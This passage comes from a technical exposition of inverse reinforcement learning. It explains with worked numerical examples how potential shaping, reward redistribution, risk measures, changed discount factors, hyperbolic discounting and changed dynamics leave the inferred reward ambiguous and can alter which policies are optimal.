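S'-redistribution turns one reward into the other, so every policy has the same value under both. An agent that maximises expected return gambles under either reward. An agent with the exponential utility and a CVaR agent at any level below about 0.92 both gamble under the steady reward and play safe under the volatile one.

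The order of policies can't reveal this difference because the agent doesn't control the odds. It can mix the safe action and the gamble in any proportion, but it can't reach one of the two states without risking the other. Comparing trajectories does reveal the difference, because landing in the second state beats playing safe by 2 to 1 under the steady reward and is far worse under the volatile reward. So a person's ranking of guaranteed outcomes is the better evidence here, though it was the worse evidence in the spacing example. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over all lotteries over trajectories determine the reward of every reachable transition up to positive scaling and potential shaping with the same potential at every start state, so S'-redistribution is not among the remaining ambiguities.

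Reward functions that depend only on the state and action have the same problem when the reward comes one step later. Suppose the agent receives its reward on leaving whichever of the two states it reaches, and the rewards are either 2 and 2 or 14 and −10. Belomestny and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit an entropy-maximising agent includes an arbitrary function f of states. Setting f to 12 in one state, −12 in the other and 0 elsewhere turns the steady reward into the volatile one, and the reward for gambling stays the same because 12 and −12 cancel on average. Even a perfect record of such an agent's behaviour therefore does not determine the spread of its returns.

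In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) studied a parallel problem with learned models of an environment, including its rewards, that give every policy the correct expected return from each state. In their example, one action produces returns spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the model replaces them with a certain return of 0. An agent that penalises variance should avoid this action, but in the model every policy looks equally good. They prove that such models are guaranteed to give the right policy only for risk measures that are increasing functions of expected return, and so only for risk-neutral agents. When rewards are at most 1 in size and γ = 0.9, all returns lie between −10 and 10. Their bound implies that in some environment with these limits, an agent that uses the model to maximise CVaR at level 0.1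 loses at least 9.

### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution all preserve the ranking of policies by expected return. The table shows which of them can change the choices of an agent whose risk measure stays fixed when its reward changes.

| The agent maximises | Scaling | Shaping, one start state | S'-redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | No effect | No effect | No effect |
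| Exponential utility | Can alter choices | No effect | Can alter choices |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | Can alter choices | No effect | Can alter choices |
| CVaR | No effect | No effect | Can alter choices |
| Expected square root of the return | No effect | Can alter choices | Can alter choices |

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can change the choices of an agent with exponential utility. Suppose its coefficient of risk aversion is 0.01 and it chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble's certainty equivalent is about 4.9, so the agent gambles. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, the sure return is 40 but the gamble's certainty equivalent is only about 38, so the agent takes the sure return. Multiplying the coefficient by 10 instead would have the same effect, so behaviour alone can't separate the scale of the reward from the agent's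 risk aversion, just as it can't separate the scale of a softmax agent's reward from its temperature. Under CVaR, scaling can't be mistaken for a change in risk aversion, because multiplying every return by 10 also multiplies the mean of the worst returns by 10 and leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

Discounting rescales returns too, which led Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) to work out when it matters. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, they show that an expected utility keeps its ranking when one multiplies all returns by γ if and only if

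f(γx) = c f(x) + (1 − c) f(0)

for every x and some fixed c between 0 and 1. The square root meets this condition on non-negative returns, with c equal to the square root of γ. The exponential doesn't. With γ = 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.1, an agent that evaluates its whole discounted return refuses the volatile gamble at the start but accepts the same gamble 19 steps later, when discounting has made the stakes small.

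Shaping adds the same constant to every return from a given start state, and many risk measures simply move with it. Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study a family of them in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. The family includes CVaR, the certainty equivalent of exponential utility and the mean–variance criterion. Each member scores a random return X by the largest value that

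η + E[u(X − η)]

can take over all numbers η, for some concave function u. If every return rises by k, then raising η by k leaves the second term as it was, so the score rises by exactly k. All options gain the same amount and their order stays put.

With other utilities, the constant can change which option the agent prefers. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its return prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10, since the expected square roots are 2 and 1.58. Giving the start state a potential of −100 and every other state a potential of 0 adds 100 to every return. The expected square roots become 10.20 and 10.24, so the agent now prefers the gamble. The extra 100 acts like existing wealth, which makes the agent less averse to a gamble of this size.

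When the start state is random, adding a potential can change even a CVaR maximiser's choices. Suppose an agent starts in A or B with equal chance and maximises CVaR at level 0.5 over its returns from both states combined. From A it can take a sure 4 or an even chance of 0 or 10, and from B it always gets 5. The worst half of its returns averages 4 if it takes the sure option and 2.5 if it gambles, because the worst half then contains the zeros and some of the fives, so the agent takes the sure 4. A potential of 10 at A lowers every return from A by 10, so the worst half now consists of all the returns from A. These average −6 with the sure option and −5 with the gamble, so the agent now gambles.

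S'-redistribution can change the spread of returns without limit. For example, the volatile gamble could pay 1,002 or −998 instead. Such changes can alter the delivery robot's choice. Under the original reward, crossing the river returns 13.5 if the parcel survives and −9 if it doesn't. A robot with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.1 values this the same as a sure 3.6, so it takes the road, which returns 6. Under the redistributed reward, every crossing returns 9, so the same robot crosses.

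### Building risk aversion into the reward

Since the spacing of rewards can express an attitude to risk, an engineer might hope to do without risk measures. The agent would still maximise expected return, but with a new reward that gives large returns less weight.

This works in the robot's environment. Applying the function 1 − exp(−0.1G) to the three possible returns gives 0.45 for the road, 0.74 for a successful crossing and −1.46 for a lost parcel. The last two come on the second step, so the engineer divides them by 0.9 to get rewards of 0.82 and −1.62. Crossing now has a policy value of 0.30, below the road's 0.45, so a robot that maximises expected return takes the road. It ranks every policy the same way as the risk-averse robot with the delivery reward. Nobody observing the robot in this environment could tell whether its caution comes from its reward or its risk measure, which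 matters if only the reward is supposed to express its values.

The method works because the robot can reach the river in only one way and has earned no reward when it gets there. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the new return can be any transformation of the old one. But the engineer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to write the new reward, and that reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

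Usually, no single reward can capture an attitude to risk in every environment. A strictly increasing utility of the return ranks all trajectories in the same order as the return itself. By the theorem on conceivable trajectories, if γ is at least 0.5, such a utility can therefore be the return of some reward only if it is linear. This rules out the standard risk-averse choices, including exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities. Practical systems nearly always meet the condition on γ, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether the result needs it.

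Bowling and colleagues trace the obstacle to an additional axiom. The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantee a utility for each whole history. Breaking this utility into rewards that depend only on the latest step also requires an axiom about how steps combine. Without discounting, this axiom is that when two histories are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them has an extra step added at the front. If the histories have payoffs of 10 and 0 and the extra step adds 5, then adding it to the better history gives an even chance of 15 or 0, and adding it to the worse one gives an even chance of 10 or 5. Both average 7.5, but an agent with a strictly concave utility prefers the second.

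An engineer can still get cautious behaviour from an ordinary reward. Skalse and Abate show that any policy that takes a fixed action in each state is optimal for some reward. They don't think this is enough for the reward to express the task, because it may still rank the other policies quite differently from how a risk-averse agent would.

A reward function also can't account for some cautious policies, because they depend on the past. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) describe someone who can take €50 for certain or try for €150 at the risk of getting nothing. They expect most people to take the risk if they have already earned €1,000 and to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. A policy that depends only on the current state can't make this distinction. They asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step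 task with monetary rewards, and 10 described policies that no rule based on the current state and step could reproduce. The sample is small and the participants only described their choices, but the effect appeared even in a small task.

One remedy is to add past earnings to the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues keep a running total, which they call stock, and show that policies based on state and stock can optimise CVaR and many expected utilities. Exponential utility doesn't need this total if there is no discounting, because past earnings of w multiply its value by exp(−αw), and a positive factor doesn't change which option is best. Dynamic programming finds a policy by working backwards from the last step. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove that, without added memory, it can exactly optimise only expected return and exponential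 utilities in undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps.

Another remedy is to apply the risk measure again at every step, to the value of whatever comes next. Mortensen and Talebi treat this recursive approach as a separate objective with its own uses. It controls risk throughout a task, whereas a measure of the total return might let the agent pass through dangerous states, but it can also be too cautious. They prove that for recursive CVaR, which averages the worst fraction τ of outcomes at each step, the data needed to learn a good policy can grow at least as fast as 1/τ² as τ shrinks. Using the worst 1% of outcomes instead of the worst 10% could therefore require a hundred times as much data.

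Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) give an example of the recursive approach in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*. A safe action earns 0. A risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state with a reward of −10 at every later step, with γ = 0.9. The risky action has the higher expected return, 0.92 against 0.83 for taking the safe action once and then choosing optimally. Under the recursive measure, the risky action scores −47.6 and the safe one 0. This result depends on when the agent receives the penalty. Another reward function could deduct 0.9 from the reward for each risky action and give 0 in the bad state. Every policy would have the same expected return from the start as before, but the recursive agent would now take the risk.

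### Inferring the reward and the risk attitude together

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator maximises expected return, perhaps with some noise. If the demonstrator is averse to risk, the method attributes the effects of that aversion to the reward. For example, one agent refuses the volatile gamble because of its exponential utility. An observer who knows that the good state has a reward of 14, and assumes that the agent maximises expected return, will conclude that the bad state has a reward of −12 or lower, since otherwise the gamble would average more than the safe reward of 1. The bad state's true reward is −10. The observer will therefore wrongly predict that the agent would give up a reward of 11 to avoid the bad state when that state is otherwise certain to occur.

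In principle, an observer can separate an agent's return function from its attitude to risk. If the agent's utility increases with return, it ranks trajectories that are certain to occur by their returns, whatever its attitude to risk. By a theorem of Skalse and Abate, a ranking of all conceivable trajectories determines the return function up to scale and a constant, provided that the observer knows the discount factor γ and γ is at least 0.5. The agent's preferences over lotteries then determine its utility function on that scale. The observer would need the agent's answers to a great many hypothetical questions, but normally has only its behaviour in one environment.

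Lazzati and Metelli show that such behaviour reveals little about the demonstrator's attitude to risk, even if the observer already knows the reward. They model the demonstrator with a reward for the task and a utility function for the attitude to risk. If the dynamics are deterministic, the utility has no effect on behaviour, so the observer learns nothing about it. If the dynamics are random, behaviour in one environment is still consistent with many utilities. Two utilities that both explain the behaviour may share no optimal policy once the dynamics or the reward change. A policy that is almost optimal under one can be far from optimal under the other, even in the original environment.

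Observing the demonstrator in more environments helps identify the utility. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the demonstrator's optimal policies under all possible dynamics and rewards determine the utility uniquely, even with only three states, two actions and two steps. An observer who can vary the odds can find the gamble that the demonstrator considers exactly as good as each sure return. The same procedure gave the middle outcome its utility of 9 or 1. Learning the reward and the utility together remains an open problem in their setting.

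Earlier methods attempted the joint problem under stronger assumptions. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) infers a cost function together with a coherent risk measure, a class that runs from the average to the worst case and includes CVaR. Coherent measures respond to scaling and added constants in the same simple way as CVaR, so an unknown reward scale isn't confused with the attitude to risk, unlike with exponential utility. The method fitted people's driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially where a collision was possible. This is good evidence that the drivers were not risk-neutral, but weaker evidence that the method correctly divided their caution between the cost function and the risk measure. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the method's environments are more restricted than MDPs, because at each stage the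 same chance event affects every state and action.

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) fits the parameters of psychological models of risk, and tests the method on a grid world and on a ride-sharing passenger's decisions. The method assumes that the agent chooses by a softmax rule in each state, so it can't represent people whose choices depend on what they have already earned.

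Another approach, taken in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023), is to design environments in which agents with different attitudes to risk would behave differently. The paper assumes that the agent's true attitude is on a finite list of candidates, and notes that identifying it becomes harder when the cost function is also unknown.

*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests what happens when the agent makes mistakes or the list of candidate risk measures is incomplete. The candidates include CVaR and other measures that weight outcomes by their rank. Even when the simulated agent picked the better option only 60% of the time, the method could begin to identify the right measure after about 100 rounds. In another test, the agent's true measure was a mixture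 not on the list, and the method's probability for a similar mixture converged to 1. That probability compares the candidates only with each other, so it can reach 1 even when all of them are wrong.

One can also fix the risk measure and infer the spread of the rewards. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) do this in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the reward for each state and action is a probability distribution. They observe that methods based on expected return can't distinguish two reward distributions with the same mean. They look for rewards under which the demonstrator's returns stochastically dominate the learner's, meaning that the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return. Every agent with a non-decreasing utility would therefore consider the demonstrator's returns at least as good.

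To compute the learner's policy, however, they choose a risk measure in advance, which in most experiments is CVaR at level 0.05. In general, assuming the wrong risk measure can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. A risk-neutral agent with the volatile reward takes the gamble, and an observer who assumes that it maximises CVaR at level 0.05 has to conclude that neither state gives a reward below 1. That would fit the steady reward, but under the agent's actual reward one of the states gives a reward of −10.

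## Different behaviour when the discount factor changes

The potential shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) cancels out only for an agent that discounts by the same γ. At a different discount factor, two rewards that differ only by this term can make different policies optimal.

People reuse rewards with new discount factors. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that developers usually treat γ as a fixed or tunable parameter, and that values near 1 can make training slow and unstable. An engineer who infers a reward from a patient person may therefore train a robot on it with a lower γ.

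### A detour that becomes worthwhile

In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, an agent can go directly from the start to the end, or go to a middle state first. The direct route gives a reward of 1, and each step of the detour gives 0. If we shape this reward at γ = 0.9, with a potential of 100 at the middle state and 0 elsewhere, entering the middle state gives a reward of 0.9 × 100 = 90, and leaving it gives −100.

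| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to end | 1 | 1 |
| Start to middle | 0 | 90 |
| Middle to end | 0 | −100 |
| **Return of the detour** at γ = 0.9 | 0 | 90 − 90 = 0 |
| **Return of the detour** at γ = 0.8 | 0 | 90 − 80 = 10 |

At γ = 0.9, the direct route is best under both rewards, so an agent's behaviour doesn't show which reward it has. At γ = 0.8, the later loss of 100 counts as only 80. The detour is then worth 10 under the shaped reward, which beats the direct route, but it is still worth nothing under the original reward.

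With a potential of X at the middle state and a new discount factor γ₂, the detour has a return of 0.9X − γ₂X = (0.9 − γ₂)X. If γ₂ is below 0.9, the agent prefers the detour whenever X is greater than 1/(0.9 − γ₂). This threshold is 10 at γ₂ = 0.8, 100 at 0.89 and 1,000 at 0.899. However close γ₂ is to 0.9, some potential reverses the choice. Negative potentials can reverse it when γ₂ is above 0.9. If X is −100 and γ₂ is 0.95, the agent receives −90 on entering the middle state and 100 on leaving it, for a return of −90 + 95 = 5.

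The shaped reward works like a loan. The agent receives 90 and repays 100 one step later, an interest rate of about 11%. An agent with γ = 0.9 is indifferent to borrowing any amount at this rate. An agent with γ = 0.89 would be willing to pay about 12%, so it gains 1 by borrowing 90 and 10 by borrowing 900. A tiny change in the discount factor can reverse the choice because the loan can be any size.

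If two rewards agree on a single best choice, they still agree on it after a small enough change in the discount factor. With a potential of 100, the direct route remains best until γ₂ falls below 0.89. But an observer who has seen only the agent's behaviour at γ = 0.9 doesn't know which potential separates the inferred reward from the true one, so they can't tell how small the change has to be.

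### How far apart the rewards can be

One can split any term that shapes a reward at γ₁ into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s').

For an agent with discount factor γ₂, the part in square brackets is ordinary shaping and doesn't affect the order of policies. The remaining term can change that order, because it adds a reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s') each time the agent enters s'. Since Φ can be any function of states, an observer who knows a reward only up to shaping at γ₁ can't rule out an arbitrary bonus or penalty for reaching each state when the discount factor is γ₂.

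Skalse and Abate prove this for every model in which shaping at γ₁ leaves behaviour unchanged, including optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents. For every true reward and every other discount factor γ₂, there is another reward that produces the same behaviour as the true one at γ₁ but has different optimal policies at γ₂. The only condition is that actions affect what happens next in at least one state. Otherwise the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

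They also measure how much the rewards can disagree, using a scale on which two rewards have a distance of 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Some pairs of rewards that behaviour at γ₁ cannot distinguish have a distance at γ₂ arbitrarily close to 1. In the detour example, potentials of 100 and −100 make the detour worth 10 and −10 at γ₂ = 0.8. The direct route is worth 1 in both cases, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. In larger environments, the proof adds a bonus for reaching some state to one reward and subtracts it from another. As the bonus grows, it outweighs what the two rewards have in common, and their distance approaches 1.

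A learning method has to pick one reward from the class. Picking one near the middle can reduce the worst-case error, but only to about half the greatest distance between two rewards in the class. No rule for picking a reward can guarantee the right optimal policies at γ₂, because the behaviour the method learns from is the same whichever reward in the class is the true one.

An observer can also be wrong about an agent's discount factor. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, and the detour gives 0 on its first step and 1.2 on its second. A softmax agent with γ = 0.8 values the two routes at 1 and 0.96. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9, and knows the other two rewards, will infer that the last step's reward is 0.96/0.9, or about 1.07. The observer has mistaken the agent's impatience for a weaker interest in what the detour leads to. If the observer then uses the inferred reward to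 train a patient robot with γ = 0.9, the robot will take the direct route, although the agent's true reward would favour the detour at that discount factor, by 1.08 to 1. Skalse and Abate prove that for the same broad class of models, an observer with the wrong discount factor has no guarantee of finding the right optimal policies for any discount factor, including the true one.

### Payment in advance

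Shaping changes when the agent gets paid. In the first table for the delivery robot, shaping took 10 off the reward for every action at the river and added 9 to the reward for the trip there. (It also took 4 off both choices at the depot, which doesn't affect the comparison between them.) Part of the payment for delivering the parcel had moved forward to the trip. At γ = 0.9 the advance of 9 and the later deduction of 10 cancel, but at any other discount factor the robot gains or loses by going to the river, whatever happens to the parcel. (Whether this makes reaching the river an end in itself is a further question about value.)

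The version of the delivery reward that penalises every mistake immediately is an extreme case. It gives 0 for going to the river, 0 on average for crossing and −3 for taking the road. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, going to the river and crossing is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 under the original reward, so the robot should take the road for 6. Under the version with immediate penalties, the river is still better, at 0 compared with −3. These penalties reflect how patient the original robot was at γ = 0.9. The actions that were best then get 0 on average and all others get a negative reward, so the river is better at every discount factor.

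Methods that learn from human preferences have the same problem when they wrongly treat regret as reward, because they learn this version with immediate penalties. A developer who later changes γ will still get the old policy.

### Discounting that is not exponential

Exponential discounting weights a reward t steps away by γ^t. Work in the behavioural sciences suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, describes people better. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) use the example of a gym to show the consequences of hyperbolic discounting.

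A customer can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home for 0. Once a member, they can exercise, which has a reward of −16, or go home for 0. If they exercise, the benefits give a reward of 30 at the next step. With k = 1, the weights of the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so at the start, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, and the customer buys the membership. Once they are a member, exercising is the present step and has a weight of 1, while the benefits have a weight of 1/2. Exercising is then worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the customer goes home.

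An exponential discounter would never abandon this plan for such a reason. The plan is worth starting only if γ is above 0.59 and worth finishing if γ is above 0.53, so whenever it is worth starting, it is also worth finishing. Exponential discounting is the only kind under which preferences between streams of reward never change just because time has passed, a result that Skalse and Abate trace to Strotz in 1955.

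With any other kind of discounting, it is no longer clear what an optimal policy is. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types of agent:

- A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve agent makes a new plan at every step without expecting to change its mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it goes home without buying.

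All three have the same reward and the same discount function. If discounting is exponential, they all reduce to the ordinary optimal agent.

Suppose an observer wants to know which policy the gym customer's reward would make optimal for someone who discounts exponentially. The table compares the original reward with an alternative, under the assumption that the customer is naïve and makes softmax errors with β = 1.

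| | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 14 |
| The step after exercising | 30 | −30 |
| How often the customer buys | 73% | 73% |
| How often a member exercises | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Under the original reward, the customer would benefit from exercise but can't bring themselves to do it. Under the alternative, they like being a member and enjoy the workout, but suffer badly afterwards. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, even with unlimited data. If buying a membership had a reward of −1 under both, a sophisticated customer would also behave the same way under both.

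Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is nearly universal in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps, for all three types of agent with softmax errors. Unless the weight of the next step relative to the present one equals γ, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. In the gym example that relative weight is 1/2. The theorem would not apply if γ were 1/2, but a companion result shows that hyperbolic discounting still causes the ambiguity in some environments. The same ambiguity arises for an observer who wants to predict a different type of agent, or one with a different discount function.

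They also describe the ambiguity exactly for naïve and sophisticated agents. It is a counterpart of potential shaping that has to be computed backwards from the end of the task, because the simple formula no longer works. They leave open an exact description for resolute agents, whose choice in a state can depend on when they reach it, and they don't try to settle which type is most like a human.

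### Restricting the possible rewards

These theorems assume that the true reward could be any function. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards can remove the ambiguity. For example, if the observer knows that the reward is non-zero for only one transition, shaping creates no ambiguity, because no two such rewards differ by shaping. In the detour example, this rules out the shaped reward, which is non-zero for three transitions, but not the original, which is non-zero for one. Their definition also counts transitions that can't happen in the environment. If we ignore those, some ambiguity remains, since a penalty of 1 for entering the middle state would produce the same behaviour as a reward of 1 for the direct route. This ambiguity is harmless here, because the direct route is optimal under both rewards at every discount factor.

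Some natural restrictions on the reward don't work. Suppose the observer knows that the reward depends only on how the task ends, as it does in chess. The direct route could end with −17 and the detour with −20. At γ = 0.9 the detour is worth −18, so the direct route is better by 1, as under the original reward, and shaping turns one reward into the other. At γ = 0.8 the detour is worth −16, so it is better than the direct route. Both endings are bad under this reward, so a less patient agent prefers to delay the ending.

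Another option is to limit the size of the potential. If Φ is at most M in absolute value, the extra reward at γ₂ is at most |γ₁ − γ₂|M per step. Apart from the usual shift by the starting potential, this changes a policy's value by at most |γ₁ − γ₂|M/(1 − γ₂). With M = 10 and a change from 0.9 to 0.89, the bound is about 0.9, so two policies with the same start keep their order if their values differ by more than about 1.8. Small changes in the discount factor are therefore safe for an observer who has good reason to rule out very large rewards that almost cancel. This is consistent with the theorem on distances, whose extreme cases need unbounded potentials.

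Economists often choose among equivalent rewards by convention. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists infer preferences mainly to predict how people would behave under new conditions, and that they face the same ambiguity as machine learning researchers. Kang describes normalisations from both fields that leave only one possible reward. A common choice is to fix the reward of one action in every state, often at zero. Shaping has one free number per state, so fixing one reward per state removes that freedom.

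Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a general form of this method to transfer rewards to environments that may have a different discount factor. They fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. They then estimate the reward from the demonstrations and solve the new problem jointly, because errors in the estimate carry over directly when the two steps are done in sequence. The joint approach cancels the leading effect of one of these errors, and they confirm its advantage in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

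With unlimited data, however, both procedures give the same answer, which is right only if the person's actual reward satisfies the normalisation. Suppose a traveller who takes the detour really does receive a reward of 90 at the middle state and −100 on leaving it. An observer who assumes that leaving gives zero reward will explain the traveller's behaviour at γ = 0.9 perfectly, but will wrongly predict that the traveller would still go directly at γ = 0.8. The observer could discover the mistake by watching the same traveller at a second discount factor, since the two rewards cancel only at γ = 0.9.

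The restriction must apply to both the learning method and the true reward. Skalse and Abate add that the restriction doesn't make the standard models of behaviour robust in general. A Boltzmann-rational model with the wrong parameters still ranks policies correctly only if, for each allowed reward, the error affects behaviour in the same way as a change of temperature. A wrong discount factor usually fails this condition because it changes some choices more than others, depending on how far away the rewards are.

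### When the discount belongs to the preferences

Another reply is that the comparison is unfair. If impatience is part of what an agent prefers, then changing γ while keeping the reward fixed creates an agent with different preferences, so its different behaviour is unsurprising.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives this view a formal basis. It starts from an agent's preferences over prospects, each consisting of a state and a policy to follow from there. Four of its seven axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its future plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action. The seventh requires that events in the very distant future make almost no difference.

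Dynamic consistency produces the discount. The utility that the agent assigns to its plans before an action and the utility it assigns to them afterwards must rank all lotteries over those plans alike. One is therefore a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If U is the utility, a the action and Π the policy that follows it, then

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s', Π)].

The constant is the reward, and the multiple Γ is the discount. The discount can depend on the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 in places, as long as the agent discounts the future in the long run.

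Pitis illustrates the need for this freedom with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. It can take a low, a middle or a high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and it can jump down one level at a time but never climb. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that involve jumping. No single discount factor fits all of these preferences, even though they satisfy all seven axioms. With γ = 0.9, rewards that reproduce the best routes give the high path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

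Even so, Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward gives every action the same utility as before, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. So we can't infer the discount factor from behaviour in one environment. In the robot example, suppose the discount factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9, and going to the river earns 4 instead of 0. The river is still worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 and the road is still worth 6. The choices at the river keep their values too, so even a Boltzmann-rational robot would behave as before. An observer can't tell whether the robot is patient and cares only about what happens to the parcel, or is impatient and also values going to the river.

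Pitis warns that the new reward may rank inferior policies differently. Suppose the robot goes to the river, then crosses with probability 0.75 and otherwise dumps the parcel. This policy is worse than taking the road for the patient robot (a value of 4.5 against 6) but better for the impatient one (6.5 against 6).

If the discount is part of an agent's preferences, the detour example no longer shows the same preferences leading to two different choices. But then a reward function without its discount only partly describes what the agent prefers, and the agent's behaviour in one environment isn't enough to determine the discount.

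### Separating time from risk

A description of an agent also includes its attitude to risk. Moghimi and colleagues let a designer choose the discount function and the risk measure independently, and keep both separate from the reward. In their example, an agent can walk to one of six targets on a grid. Each target offers two equally likely payoffs, except T4, which always gives 20. T1 is the nearest, and each later target is two steps further away than the one before. The table shows the best target for each combination of preferences. Exponential utilities with coefficients of 0.5 and 1.5 represent the two degrees of risk aversion.

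| Attitude to risk | Exponential discounting, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | T2 (70 or 0) | T1 (40 or 0) |
| Moderately averse | T3 (40 or 10) | T5 (70 or 20) |
| Strongly averse | T4 (20 for certain) | T6 (40 or 30) |

All six agents have the same rewards but go to different targets. Hyperbolic discounting leads the risk-neutral agent to a nearer target and both risk-averse agents to more distant ones, so it does not simply make an agent less patient. The weight of a reward halves over the first step, which favours the nearest gamble, but beyond the fourth step each further delay reduces the weight by a smaller proportion than at γ = 0.8. This makes waiting for a safer payoff more attractive to the risk-averse agents, which want to avoid the all-or-nothing gambles nearby.

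Such agents need policies that depend on time, because a policy that ignores time can't carry out a plan based on changing discount weights. Moghimi and colleagues borrow an example in which someone can have $1 at a given step or $1.10 one step later. With k = 1, a hyperbolic discounter takes the $1 if it is available immediately, but prefers to wait if the first payment is more than nine steps away. An exponential discounter makes the same choice at every distance. Moghimi and colleagues therefore let the policy depend on the time and on the rewards so far, and maximise the objective as it stood at the start, as a resolute agent would. In their experiments, which included Atari games, this method outperformed an earlier one for hyperbolic discounting that used policies that ignored time.

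Their method builds agents from known preferences, which is easier than inferring preferences from behaviour. Suppose an observer watches the strongly risk-averse hyperbolic agent walk to T6 and assumes the agent is risk-neutral and discounts exponentially at γ = 0.8. If the observer knows the payoffs of the other targets, they have to conclude that T6's average payoff is at least 209, when it is really 35.

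## Different behaviour when the environment's dynamics change

The delivery reward and the redistributed reward stop agreeing if crossings succeed only half the time, although nothing but the transition probabilities has changed. Such changes are common in practice. Engineers train robots in simulators whose dynamics differ slightly from those of the real world, or collect demonstrations in one place and use the learned reward in another. (States that the agent never met in the old environment raise a separate problem.)

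### A grid that stops being slippery

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent on a square grid that can move up, down, left or right. An agent that walks off one edge reappears at the opposite one. In the old environment, the ground is slippery. An agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability 1/3. The other moves slip in the same way. In the new environment, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

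The reward depends on where the agent lands relative to where it was. These two rewards fit the example:

| | Plain reward | Diagonal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Landing straight to the right | 1 | −1 |
| Landing on either right diagonal | 1 | 2 |
| Landing straight to the left | −1 | 1 |
| Landing on either left diagonal | −1 | −2 |
| Landing straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| **Average for moving right**, slippery ground | 1 | (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 |
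| **Average for moving right**, firm ground | 1 | −1 |

On slippery ground, both rewards average 1 for moving right, −1 for moving left and 0 for moving up or down. Every policy has the same value under both, so agents with these rewards behave identically, even when they make mistakes. On firm ground, agents never land on a diagonal. An agent with the plain reward then always moves right, an agent with the diagonal reward always moves left, and the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

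A much smaller change can have the same effect. Suppose the chance of slipping falls from two in three to 66%, and the reward is −199 for landing straight to the right and 101 for each right diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Moving right averages (−199 + 101 + 101)/3 = 1 before the change and 0.34 × (−199) + 0.66 × 101 = −1 after it, so left becomes the better move. As with the discount factor, a smaller change requires larger rewards to reverse the choice. An observer who knows that no reward is larger than 10 in size can conclude that this change shifts the average for moving right by at most about 0.13.

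### How little the old environment settles

Skalse and colleagues prove that behaviour in the old environment can fail to constrain the average rewards in the new one at all. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some S'-redistribution of the true reward gives those actions exactly those averages under the new dynamics and leaves all averages under the old dynamics unchanged.

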